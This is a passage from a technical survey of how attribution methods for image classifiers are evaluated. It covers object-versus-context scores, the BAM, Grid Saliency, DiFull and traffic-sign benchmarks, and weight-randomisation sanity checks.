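where ā is the mean of the two accuracies. Suppose a model scores 0.9 with a noisy background and 0.7 with a noisy object. The mean is 0.8, so RFS = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A positive value means that noise on the object does more damage, and the denominator adjusts for how large the gap could possibly be at that mean accuracy.

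Moayeri and colleagues found that RFS differed widely between models, but that the models' Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree on average. Someone who estimated context reliance from the maps would have missed most of the difference between models.

Once the tester has the outputs, a prediction filter removes pairs in which the predicted class changed. In the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, or FASS, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keep a pair (x, x′) only if

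argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)

where argmax picks the class with the highest output. FASS distorts whole pictures and does not replace backgrounds, but the same rule works for changed-context pairs.

Under this rule, the pair would pass even if a model gave "dog" a probability of 0.97 on the lawn and 0.38 on the beach, with "wolf" at 0.35. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a stricter option, but chose the simpler rule because it needs no threshold. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, applied such a limit to software that detects attacks on computer networks. The predicted class had to stay the same, and the probability of an attack could change by at most 0.05.

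Even within that limit, the raw scores can change substantially. In a two-class model, when a probability rises only from 0.990 to 0.999, the gap between the two raw scores grows from 4.6 to 6.9. A method that explains the raw score has to account for that change, so testers should record both the probability and the raw scores.

Filtering also changes which cases the test covers. The filter discards pairs in which the beach changed the model's prediction from "dog" to "wolf", and these are often the pairs where the context mattered most. A model that depends heavily on backgrounds may be left with a small set of unusually easy pairs. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore report the fraction of pairs retained alongside the stability scores.

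Filtering images separately for each model may leave the models with different test sets. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, avoids this by keeping only images that all three of its architectures classified correctly in both phases of training. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes every image that any model got wrong, and users often want errors explained.

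### Scoring the object and the context

Let aᵢ be the attribution score at position i, O the set of positions on the object, and C the positions in the context. When no score is negative, the object share is

object share = Σ_O aᵢ / (Σ_O aᵢ + Σ_C aᵢ)

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this measure as the "energy-based pointing game". It marked objects with rectangular boxes, which include some background at the corners, and noted that exact outlines would be more accurate.

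The object share can change when nothing about the object's own score does. Here are three maps of the same dog:

| Map | Object total | Context total | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Dog on a beach | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Lawn map with every score halved | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

The dog scores 6 on both the lawn and the beach, but its share falls from 0.60 to 0.33 because the context's total rises. A tester who saw only the share might conclude that the model relied less on the dog in the beach image. Halving every value in the lawn map lowers the dog's score from 6 to 3 but leaves its share at 0.60.

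Heatmap software can also make an object's attribution seem to change when it hasn't. The software often divides each map's scores by the highest one before assigning colours. If the dog's highest score is 3 in both maps, but the context's highest score rises from 2 to 6, the dog goes from full brightness to half brightness. Testers should therefore compare the raw totals first.

Some methods limit how much the totals can differ. Integrated Gradients has the completeness property, so two maps with the same baseline and exactly the same output must have the same total. The object's share of that total then changes only if the object's score changes. With this method, the totals of 10 and 18 in the example would mean that the output had risen by 8, which a filter based only on the class could miss.

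The tester also has to decide how to handle negative scores. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) first applies min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the range. Suppose two object pixels score 3 and 1, and two context pixels score 0 and −1. If the tester counts only positive scores, the object share is 1. After min-max normalisation the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the share falls to 0.86. It falls because the context pixel that scored 0 now has a positive score, and a real photograph may contain thousands of such pixels.

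The share also depends on the object's size. A completely flat map gives a share of 0.20 to an object that fills a fifth of the picture and 0.80 to one that fills four fifths. *Score-CAM* left out images in which the object took up more than half the frame. Another solution is the mean score in a region:

mean over O = Σ_O aᵢ / |O|

where |O| is the number of positions on the object. The tester computes the same mean for the context and compares the two. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted pictures by the difference between these means, the lowest-ranked ones revealed classifiers that looked for water when identifying ships and for twigs when identifying birds.

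A location score can also use only the map's highest point. In *READ* (2026), a study of explanations for video classifiers, a method called MambaLRP placed this point inside the labelled regions more often than the paper's own method did, but the paper's method put a larger share of its positive score in those regions. Both can be true because a map can have its highest point on the object and still have low positive scores spread over everything else.

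### Comparing two maps point by point

Totals and means can stay the same while the heat moves from the dog's head to its tail. To detect this, testers compare the two maps position by position. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank, from lowest to highest, and computes

ρ = cov(r, r′) / (σ_r × σ_r′)

where r and r′ are the ranks in the two maps, cov is their covariance and σ is a standard deviation. The result is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. It ignores the size of the scores, so it would not notice that every score had halved. Maps with many equal scores need a rule for ties. If the software orders ties by position, two blank regions will appear to agree perfectly.

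FASS rescales the correlation to (ρ + 1)/2, so it runs from 0 to 1. This makes weak agreement look stronger than it is. Integrated Gradients' rescaled value of 0.603 on ImageNet corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.21. Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to 0.93.

The overlap of the top k points asks whether the maps agree on the most important places:

J = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

where T and T′ are the sets of the k highest-scoring positions. The top part counts the positions in both sets and the bottom part counts those in either. FASS uses k = 100, out of 150,528 values per picture. Grad-CAM's average of 0.314 on ImageNet is what two maps would score if they shared about 48 of their top 100 values. For Integrated Gradients the average was 0.060, or about 11 shared values. That sounds poor, but two random selections would share fewer than one on average.

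Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two maps. For each window it computes

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2cov + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

where μ and μ′ are the average scores in the window, σ² and σ′² are the variances, cov is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares the pattern. If the window is blank in both maps, SSIM is 1, so a large empty background can raise the average. Near the dog's outline, a window also covers part of the context, and a change in the beach can lower what appears to be the object's score.

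These scores can lead to different conclusions about the same method. On ImageNet, LIME had an SSIM of 0.342, about half that of Integrated Gradients at 0.706, but their rescaled rank correlations were close, at 0.582 and 0.603. FASS averages SSIM, rank correlation and top-k overlap into one number but also reports them separately, which is more useful for diagnosis. If only the object's attributions are expected to stay constant, the tester should compute these scores on the object alone, because the context's attributions can reasonably change when the context does.

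### Why agreement needs a sensitivity score

To catch constant maps, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, pair agreement with a test of whether the map changes when the prediction does. They define

consistency = average SSIM over pairs with the same prediction

sensitivity = average (1 − SSIM) over pairs with different predictions

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

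The last line is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A map of random noise, redrawn each time, also scores low because its consistency is close to 0.

To make the pairs, Daroya and colleagues changed the colour, sharpness or brightness of pictures, or flipped, shifted or rotated them. They included these changes in the models' training so that the edited pictures would be familiar. To test sensitivity, they also compared a finished model with versions saved earlier in its training. When they rotated or flipped a picture, they undid the rotation or flip on its map before comparing the maps. FASS omits this step, so a map that correctly follows a rotated object scores lower. Testers also need this correction whenever they paste the object in a new position.

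Across five datasets and eight types of model, Grad-CAM had the highest overall COSE at 64.7%, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 61.3%. But on a dataset of 200 bird species, Grad-CAM scored 44.0% with a ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients scored 60.1%. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas hide the small differences between species. With one of the vision transformers, however, Grad-CAM had the best score on the same birds.

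COSE assumes that a different prediction calls for a different map, but a model may use the beak to recognise two different species, and then highlighting the beak both times is correct. The assumption that the same prediction calls for the same map can also fail, as it did for the cow detector. COSE is therefore good at detecting constant and random maps, but a high value does not establish that a map is faithful.

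Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* replaces the yes-or-no condition with a graded one. The method hides random groups of patches thousands of times and records how much the prediction and the map change each time. It then estimates how much each patch matters to the prediction and to the map, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates. This measure detects changes in confidence that leave the predicted class unchanged. But a map must still follow the output to score well, and the cow detector's exact Shapley values do not.

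A changed map also needs a baseline, because any edit may disturb the map a little. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this argument about language models. If changing a person's gender in a prompt alters the answers, gender may not be the cause, since harmless rewording can alter them just as much. For images, a tester can paste the dog onto a second, similar lawn as a control. The move to the beach is informative only to the extent that it changes the map more than the move between lawns does.

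### A complete test protocol

1. Define reliance and write down the expected result before computing any maps. For example: "The dog's Shapley value should stay within 5% when sand replaces grass, because this model adds the evidence from dog and background." The tolerance should reflect the precision of the method.
2. Choose objects with accurate masks and paste each one, at the same size and position, onto several backgrounds of each kind. Include control pairs with two similar backgrounds, and inspect the pictures for leftover rims, missing parts and duplicate objects.
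3. Run the model on every picture and on the backgrounds without the object. Record the predicted class, its raw score and its probability. Measure context reliance from these outputs.
4. Apply the prediction filter with a stated limit on the change in score or confidence. Report how many pairs remain for each model and each type of background, and analyse the rejected pairs separately.
5. Compute the maps for the same class with the same settings and baseline. For methods that involve random sampling, such as LIME, repeat the calculation on an unchanged picture to find out how much the map varies by itself.
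6. Compare the raw totals and means for the object and the context before normalising anything. Then calculate the object share, and use rank correlation, top-k overlap and SSIM on the object to see whether the heat has moved within it.
7. Run the same scores on cases where the map should change. These can be pairs in which the model is known to use the two contexts differently, or one picture shown to two models with different context reliance. Include a constant map and a random map as baselines.
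8. Compare the results with the control pairs and with the expectation from the first step. Report agreement and sensitivity separately as well as any combined score, since a COSE of 0.60 can come from 0.60 on both parts or from 0.90 on one and 0.45 on the other.

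## Tests on models whose use of context is known

When an attribution map highlights the grass around a dog, the classifier may be using the grass or the attribution method may be wrong. Researchers can find out which by building a classifier whose use of the grass they know in advance. The method is wrong if it highlights grass that the classifier cannot use, or if it fails to highlight grass that the classifier depends on.

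The designer has to know what the classifier uses, not only what its training pictures contain. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in a dataset from those that influence a model's prediction. A designer can put grass behind every dog, but the network may ignore it and recognise the dogs by their ears. An attribution map that doesn't highlight the grass would then be correct, even though grass predicts the label perfectly.

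### BAM: one picture and two classifiers

*BIM* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced the benchmark now called BAM, which consists of 100,000 pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, with ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Each object is between a third and half the size of the scene and is placed at random. Every picture has an object label, such as "dog", and a scene label, such as "bamboo forest". All the objects appear equally often in all the scenes, so neither the object nor the scene gives a clue to the other.

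Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object in an image and another to name the scene. When a dog is pasted onto a forest, the dog is the object classifier's target and the forest is its context. For the scene classifier, the forest is the target and the dog is context that does not help identify the scene.

They then removed one part of the picture at a time to check what each classifier had learned. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

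| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change, so Yang and Kim also compared predictions picture by picture. About 98% of each classifier's correct predictions remained correct without the context. They also measured the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without the context, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Its median was about 0.00000008 for pictures that the classifier got right both times.

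This is good evidence that the context hardly matters for a typical picture. It is weaker evidence about the raw class scores, which can change a lot while the probabilities barely change. A small median also doesn't rule out larger effects in some pictures.

### The three BAM metrics

All three metrics start from the mean attribution score of the dog's pixels,

g(f, x) = Σ_dog eᵢ / |dog|

where f is the classifier, x is the picture and eᵢ is the score of pixel i. Yang and Kim count only positive scores, because they want to catch methods that give credit where none is due. They also leave out pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

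The model contrast score (MCS) compares the two classifiers on the same pictures:

MCS = average g(object classifier) − average g(scene classifier)

The dog should score high for the object classifier and low for the scene classifier, so a larger difference is better. A method that gave every pixel a score of zero would correctly assign no importance to the dog for the scene classifier, but its MCS would be zero.

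The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene classifier. It compares the same patch of the picture before and after the dog covers it:

IDR = share of pictures where g(with dog) < g(without dog)

The dog covers part of the forest, which the classifier may use. The classifier ignores the dog, so the score for that patch should fall when the dog is added. Choosing pixels at random gives 50% on this metric. Even a perfect method might not reach 100%, because the dog sometimes covers a patch of sky that the classifier was not using. The correct scores with and without the dog would then be equal, and the metric counts a tie as a failure.

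The input independence rate (IIR) asks whether the score stays the same when a dog appears but the output does not change. It needs no specially trained classifier, because the dog itself is adjusted to fit the model. Yang and Kim start with a picture of a dog and alter its pixels by gradient descent, minimising

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + R

where δ is the change the dog makes to the picture. The first term keeps the output close to the original. The second rewards a visible change, since otherwise the easiest solution would be no dog at all. R keeps the pixel values valid and the changes inside the dog's outline. The result still looks like a dog. The metric is then

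IIR = share of pictures where |g(x + δ) − g(x)| / g(x) < t

with t set to 10%, roughly the point at which Yang and Kim could see a difference in the heatmaps.

### What BAM found

Grad-CAM and TCAV had the two highest MCS values over 10,000 pictures. TCAV estimates how much a concept such as "dog" influences a class across many pictures, and it produces no heatmap.

Yang and Kim also varied how much the scene classifier relied on the dog. They trained ten versions, adding dogs to one scene class in the first version, to two in the second, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing them lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained dogs, removing them lowered it only from 95% to 93%. A faithful method should assign the dog less importance as this drop shrinks. TCAV tracked the drop most closely, and Grad-CAM did so nearly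 as closely. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in them for every version.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the IDR. Most methods failed the IIR on more than 80% of the pictures, but these two were exceptions. Yang and Kim describe these failures as wrongly attributing importance to the dog. They point out that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the pixel values, so a visible dog easily shows up in the map.

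The other methods' failures may look worse than they are. The IIR is based on the assumption that if the output doesn't change, the score shouldn't either, which is the same inference that failed for the cow detector. Counting only positive scores adds another problem. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of its pixels, and a patch of forest contributes +1. A dog then replaces the forest, and its head contributes +3 and its body −2. The output is the same, and a map that shows all these contributions is exact. But the positive total has risen from 1 to 3, so the metric records a failure.

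A method can also pass the IIR by reacting to very little, and a map that never changes would score 100%. The plain gradient's good IIR result should therefore be read with its low MCS, which means that its maps gave the dog similar scores whether the classifier was detecting dogs or forests. Its maps were not constant, since it did well on the IDR, but a developer could not rely on them to tell which of the two classifiers was in use.

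Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise the benchmark for comparing models instead of measuring how good a map is. This criticism applies to the MCS, but the IDR and IIR each need only one model. None of the three metrics specifies what the dog's score should be, only that it should be higher, lower or about the same.

### Grid Saliency: a model that needs its context

In BAM's main experiment the context is useless, so a method that ignores all context does well. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) built networks that do depend on context. These networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel, so a tester can ask why the network labelled one particular object as it did.

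Their method, Grid Saliency, keeps the object fixed and looks for the smallest part of the context that the network needs to label it. It first replaces everything outside the object with a plain colour. Then it lets parts of the context back in through a mask M, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and finds the mask that minimises

λ · Σ M + (1/|R|) · Σ_R max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0)

where R is the set of the object's pixels, f is the network's score for the class at each of them, x is the full picture and x_M is the picture seen through the mask. The first term makes the visible area small. The second penalises any loss of confidence in the object's label. If the network can label the object without help, the best mask is empty.

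In one photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. Grid Saliency highlighted the road. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly, which agreed with the map.

To test the method systematically, they placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the unbiased dataset, every texture was equally likely to appear with every digit. In the strongly biased one, a particular texture appeared in every image of a particular digit, such as 2, and in no other images. In the weakly biased one, the texture always accompanied that digit but sometimes appeared with others. Five textures and ten digits gave 50 combinations, each in a strong and a weak version.

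Hoyer and colleagues confirmed that the networks had learned the association by testing them on unbiased pictures. The networks segmented the biased digit clearly worse there, and the drop was larger when the bias was strong. They then scored the maps on two measures. Context bias detection is the mean attribution over the context, which should be high for the biased digit and low for the rest. Context bias localisation is the share of the context's attribution that falls on the half with the associated texture, and picking a half at random gives 0.5.

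Grid Saliency scored above 0.9 for localisation with both strong and weak biases. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, scored about 0.5. Integrated Gradients detected the bias about as well as Grid Saliency, but it also gave high context scores to digits with no bias of their own.

Some of those high scores may be correct. Creating a bias for the digit 9 also made segmentation of the digit 4 worse on unbiased pictures, so the background could affect digits other than the one with the special texture. The comparison used a modified Integrated Gradients, which took the size of the averaged gradient without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. Its scores no longer add up to the change in output, so the result is weak evidence about the standard version.

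The localisation task was also easy for a coarse method like Grid Saliency, which used a mask of only 4 by 4 cells and had to choose between two halves of the picture. But Hoyer and colleagues smoothed the gradient maps to the same resolution, so coarseness alone does not explain why those maps did no better than chance.

They also applied Grid Saliency to street photographs, where nobody knew the correct map. When a network correctly labelled someone as a rider, 22% of the context's attribution fell on bicycles. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian, 10% fell on bicycles and 24% on buildings. These results are plausible, and the method checks its masks by running the network, but they are weaker evidence than the digit results, where the designers had put the clue in a known place.

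### GridPG and DiFull: cutting off the context

Training can discourage a network from using context but can't guarantee that it doesn't. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) therefore changed the network's connections in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*.

They started from the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, which arranges photographs from different classes in a grid. It treats a whole cell as the object and measures that cell's share of the positive scores. In a two-by-two grid, a flat map scores 0.25 and a map confined to the correct cell scores 1. To limit interference between cells, the test uses only photographs that the classifier identifies with at least 99% confidence.

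Even so, the other cells can contribute. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The classifier identified each dog correctly when it was shown alone, but in the grid, the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. An attribution map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful, but it would still get a lower GridPG score.

Their alternative, DiFull, processes each cell separately and gives each its own final classification step. The score for the top-left photograph depends only on that cell, so any attribution in another cell is an error. Covering the other cells with grey would not remove their influence, because a classifier can react to the position and shape of a grey patch.

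They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner. A method that responds to dog-like features will highlight both dogs, while a faithful method should highlight only the dog in the top left. Grad-CAM highlighted both when applied at its usual late layer.

An invented example shows why. Suppose one feature has the value 4 in the two cells with dogs and 0 in the other two. The output depends only on the top-left cell, which contains a dog, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four cells, which gives a weight of ¼, then multiplies the whole feature grid by that weight, so both dogs get a score of 1. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own gradient, gives the top-left dog 4 and the other dog 0. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, Layer-CAM did not have this fault.

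Methods that work backwards from the output, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, did almost perfectly on DiFull. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is zero by definition. On GridPG, their pixel-level maps were so noisy that they put nearly as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. DiFull also doesn't test whether the attribution inside the correct cell is in the right place.

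Occlusion, which slides a patch over the picture and records how the output changes, also did well on DiFull, because covering a disconnected cell has no effect. RISE did poorly. It covers random parts of the picture many times and gives credit to whatever was visible when the score was high, so a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it is visible together with the dog that affects the score.

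Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting unlike typical networks. They added a more natural version, DiPart, which keeps the separate classification steps but processes the grid as one picture, so a cell's score can depend on its neighbours near the borders. DiPart gave results similar to those of DiFull.

Rao and colleagues also found that the GridPG ranking depends on the layer at which each method is applied. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, whereas gradient methods usually explain all of it, which is harder. When Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were applied to the same late layer as Grad-CAM, they located the correct cell about as well as it did. A benchmark that compares methods at their usual layers may therefore reflect differences between the layers more than differences between the methods.

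The follow-up paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and found the same trends. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the output score among the units of each layer in turn until they reach the pixels. One version of LRP located the correct cell better than every other method, but the result depended heavily on the rules for dividing the score. LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues point out that someone could rewrite a DiFull network so that LRP gave credit to disconnected cells, without changing the network's outputs.

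### Road signs in matching and random surroundings

More recent work uses more realistic pictures. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered 541,200 pictures of 82 types of German traffic sign, divided into six datasets. In three of them, each sign stood where German traffic rules make it most likely, so a wildlife warning appeared in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. The three datasets of each kind differed in the amount of camera movement.

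Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and computed maps for the same 16,400 pictures. Any difference between two maps of a picture therefore came from the network or the method, not from the picture. Their main measure was the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. These are the averages for networks trained without camera movement:

| Network | Method | Random surroundings | Matching surroundings |
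|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kernel SHAP | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Kernel SHAP | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If networks learn to use informative surroundings, the sign's share should be lower in the last column. Across all levels of camera movement, it was lower in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of patches, and in seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The differences were between 0.005 and 0.026 for Kernel SHAP and up to 0.128 for Grad-CAM.

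The choice of method often mattered more than the change in training. For the first ConvNeXt-Small, switching from Kernel SHAP to Grad-CAM lowered the sign's share by 0.11, about four times the effect of matching surroundings under Kernel SHAP. Matching surroundings made this network rely less on the sign according to Kernel SHAP, but more according to Grad-CAM.

The accuracy results don't establish how much each network relied on the surroundings, because the networks barely needed them. After full training, a ConvNeXt-Small trained on matching surroundings classified 99.89% of signs correctly in matching surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. The version trained on random surroundings scored 99.88% and 99.83%. Training on matching surroundings thus increased the drop in accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of the 49,200 test pictures. Sielemann and colleagues precisely controlled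 the association between signs and surroundings in the data, but each network's reliance on context is known much less well than in BAM. Changes in the raw scores would have been more informative than accuracies so close to 100%.

Although the difference in accuracy was small, networks trained on matching surroundings always did better in matching surroundings than those trained on random ones. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not necessarily a fault, since it can improve accuracy on the kind of pictures the network will be used on.

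They also found that networks trained only on triangular signs put more of their attribution on the sign than networks trained on every shape. For ConvNeXt-Small, the share on triangular signs rose from 0.58 to 0.66, an increase about three times the largest effect of the surroundings under Kernel SHAP. The likely explanation, and another reason for heat outside the sign, is that a network needs to see the sign's edge against the background to tell a triangle from a circle. It no longer needs to when every sign is a triangle. But these networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, so the easier task may account for part of the increase.

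### Small shapes on busy scenes

The 2026 benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* again makes context useless. Its images show circles, squares and triangles drawn over *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The shapes are filled or empty and vary in size, colour and rotation. Some are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse heatmaps.

Unlike BAM, this benchmark supplies a complete correct map, consisting of the shape's outline filled in as a mask. It scores an attribution map L against the mask G by cosine similarity:

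similarity = (L · G) / (‖L‖ × ‖G‖)

A perfect match gives 1. If the shape covers 4% of the picture, a completely flat map gives √0.04 = 0.2.

The mask treats every pixel of the shape as equally important, which the classifiers' accuracy of about 99% doesn't establish. A network could tell a square from a triangle by its corners, and a faithful map would then highlight the corners and lose points for leaving out the sides. Empty shapes are a bigger problem, because a network has to use the inside of the ring, where the picture shows the background scene, to tell an empty circle from a filled one.

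*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses the masks mainly to test other evaluation scores. It ran ten attribution methods on four networks and checked which scores agreed best with each map's similarity to the mask. A popular score called Average Drop agreed least. It dims the picture according to the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses, so a map that leaves everything visible scores well. A useless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real ones.

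A new score, ARCC, agreed best. It is the harmonic mean of three parts. The first removes pixels in order of their attribution and checks that the most important ones matter more than the least important. The second dims the unimportant regions, recomputes the map, and checks that it stays similar. The third is higher for maps that highlight a small area. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds with removable parts, ARCC did about as well as the pixel-removal score alone.

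Such a score is useful because it also works on ordinary photographs. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Integrated Gradients had an average ARCC of 0.44 with a VGG11 network but only 0.17 with Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. However, ARCC is biased in tests of context because it rewards small maps. The correct answer in the shape benchmark is always a compact object, so ARCC will tend to agree with it. If a classifier relies on a whole meadow, the faithful map is large and ARCC will penalise it.

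### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

A developer may object that nobody deploys a classifier with disconnected cells, or one that labels the scene in images with dogs pasted into them. An attribution method could fail on such models and work on normal ones, or the reverse.

Yang and Kim answer part of this objection. They accept that some of their pictures look unnatural but say this does no harm, because the pasted object only marks a region of the picture. Their classifiers are standard ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, which answers the worry about strange architectures. The worry about strange training remains, since a network that has learned to ignore pasted objects may respond to them differently from one that has never seen any.

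A failure on a built model disproves any claim that the method works on every network. Whether the failure matters for a particular network depends on its cause. Grad-CAM failed on DiFull because it averaged the gradient over positions that affected the output differently. In a standard ResNet, the last grid of features is averaged over positions and passed through one linear layer, so each feature's gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing. In the original VGG networks, the last grid goes into layers with separate weights for every position, so the gradient can vary between positions and the same failure can occur.

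Success carries over less easily, even from one built model to another. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in BAM but highlighted the wrong dog in DiFull. Architecture can also matter. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the maps of gradient times input made them much better at locating the right cell on a VGG11 but not on a ResNet-18. They suspected that batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, caused the difference, and adding it to the VGG11 removed most of the benefit.

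*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, sets the networks' weights by hand instead of training them, because a trained network may not follow the rule that generated its data. An attribution map based on that rule may then be wrong for the network. With weights set by hand, the designer knows exactly what the model computes, but the model is even less like the ones people use.

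FunnyBirds offers a compromise, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have extended to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The designer trains an ordinary network on synthetic pictures, then uses leave-one-out to measure how much the network relies on each part. To remove a wing, for example, a graphics program redraws the bird without it, so the removal leaves no hole or rough edge. The reference values come from the trained network, whatever it has learned. But they favour attribution methods that define reliance as leave-one-out does, so an exact Shapley value could count as an error.

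Developers can make these tests more relevant to their own model by running them on the architecture they plan to use. They could fine-tune one copy of the network on BAM's object labels and another on its scene labels, repeat the accuracy checks, and see whether their attribution method distinguishes the two copies. If it doesn't, they have good reason not to use its maps to judge how much the original network relies on context. If it does, the method has passed only on models similar to the original, with different weights and training pictures.

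## How an unreliable attribution method breaks the test

The result of a consistency test depends both on how the model used the object and on whether the attribution method is faithful. The table shows the possibilities for the simplest version of the test, which requires the object's scores to match.

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the object equally in both pictures | "Consistent", which is correct | "Consistent" if the map ignores the new background (false pass); "inconsistent" if it reacts to something the model didn't use (false alarm when people blame the model) |
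| The model used the object differently | "Inconsistent", and the maps are right (false alarm when people blame the method) | "Consistent" if the map misses the change (false pass); "inconsistent" if the map changes, perhaps for an unrelated reason |

The tester sees only the result, and either result can come from three of the four cells. A false pass does the most harm when the model's use of the object has changed, because the tester misses the change they were looking for. When the use hasn't changed, the conclusion about this model happens to be right, but the tester may then trust the method with another model.

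### Maps that barely respond to the model

An attribution map can't reveal a change in a model's reasoning if the map hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers to erase what it had learned, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and recomputed the map after each step.

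Randomising all the trained weights in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 17 steps. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same even after the last step. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

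A false pass is likely with Guided Backpropagation, because its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model. A dog copied pixel for pixel has the same edges on the lawn and on the beach, so its scores could match even for a classifier that relies on the lawn to recognise it.

After several steps of randomising the weights, the bird in one photograph was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the rank correlation between signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately. In an invented example of how this can happen, three pixels have the values 0, 0.1 and 1, and randomising the weights changes their gradients from 2, −3 and 1 to −1, 2 and −2. Gradient times input then changes from 0, −0.3 and 1 to 0, 0.2 and −2. The absolute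 scores rank the pixels identically, because the pixel values dominate, while the signed scores rank them in reverse. Taking absolute values before comparing two maps therefore makes a false pass more likely.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the weight randomisation test depends on the images used, which complicates the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. The paper trained separate networks to identify one or the other object in images that contained two. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images, with maps that highlighted the object the network was trained to identify and differed from those of a random network. In BAM, however, its maps hardly changed with how much the model relied on the dog.

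Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights, but suggested that randomisation may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a map could then be noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the check and took low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

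### Maps that copy whatever is visible

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared the effect of what a network had learned with the effect of what was visible in the picture. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 photographs. In the first group's training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the right answer. In the second group's data, it appeared on half of each and gave no clue. The third group was trained without the watermark.

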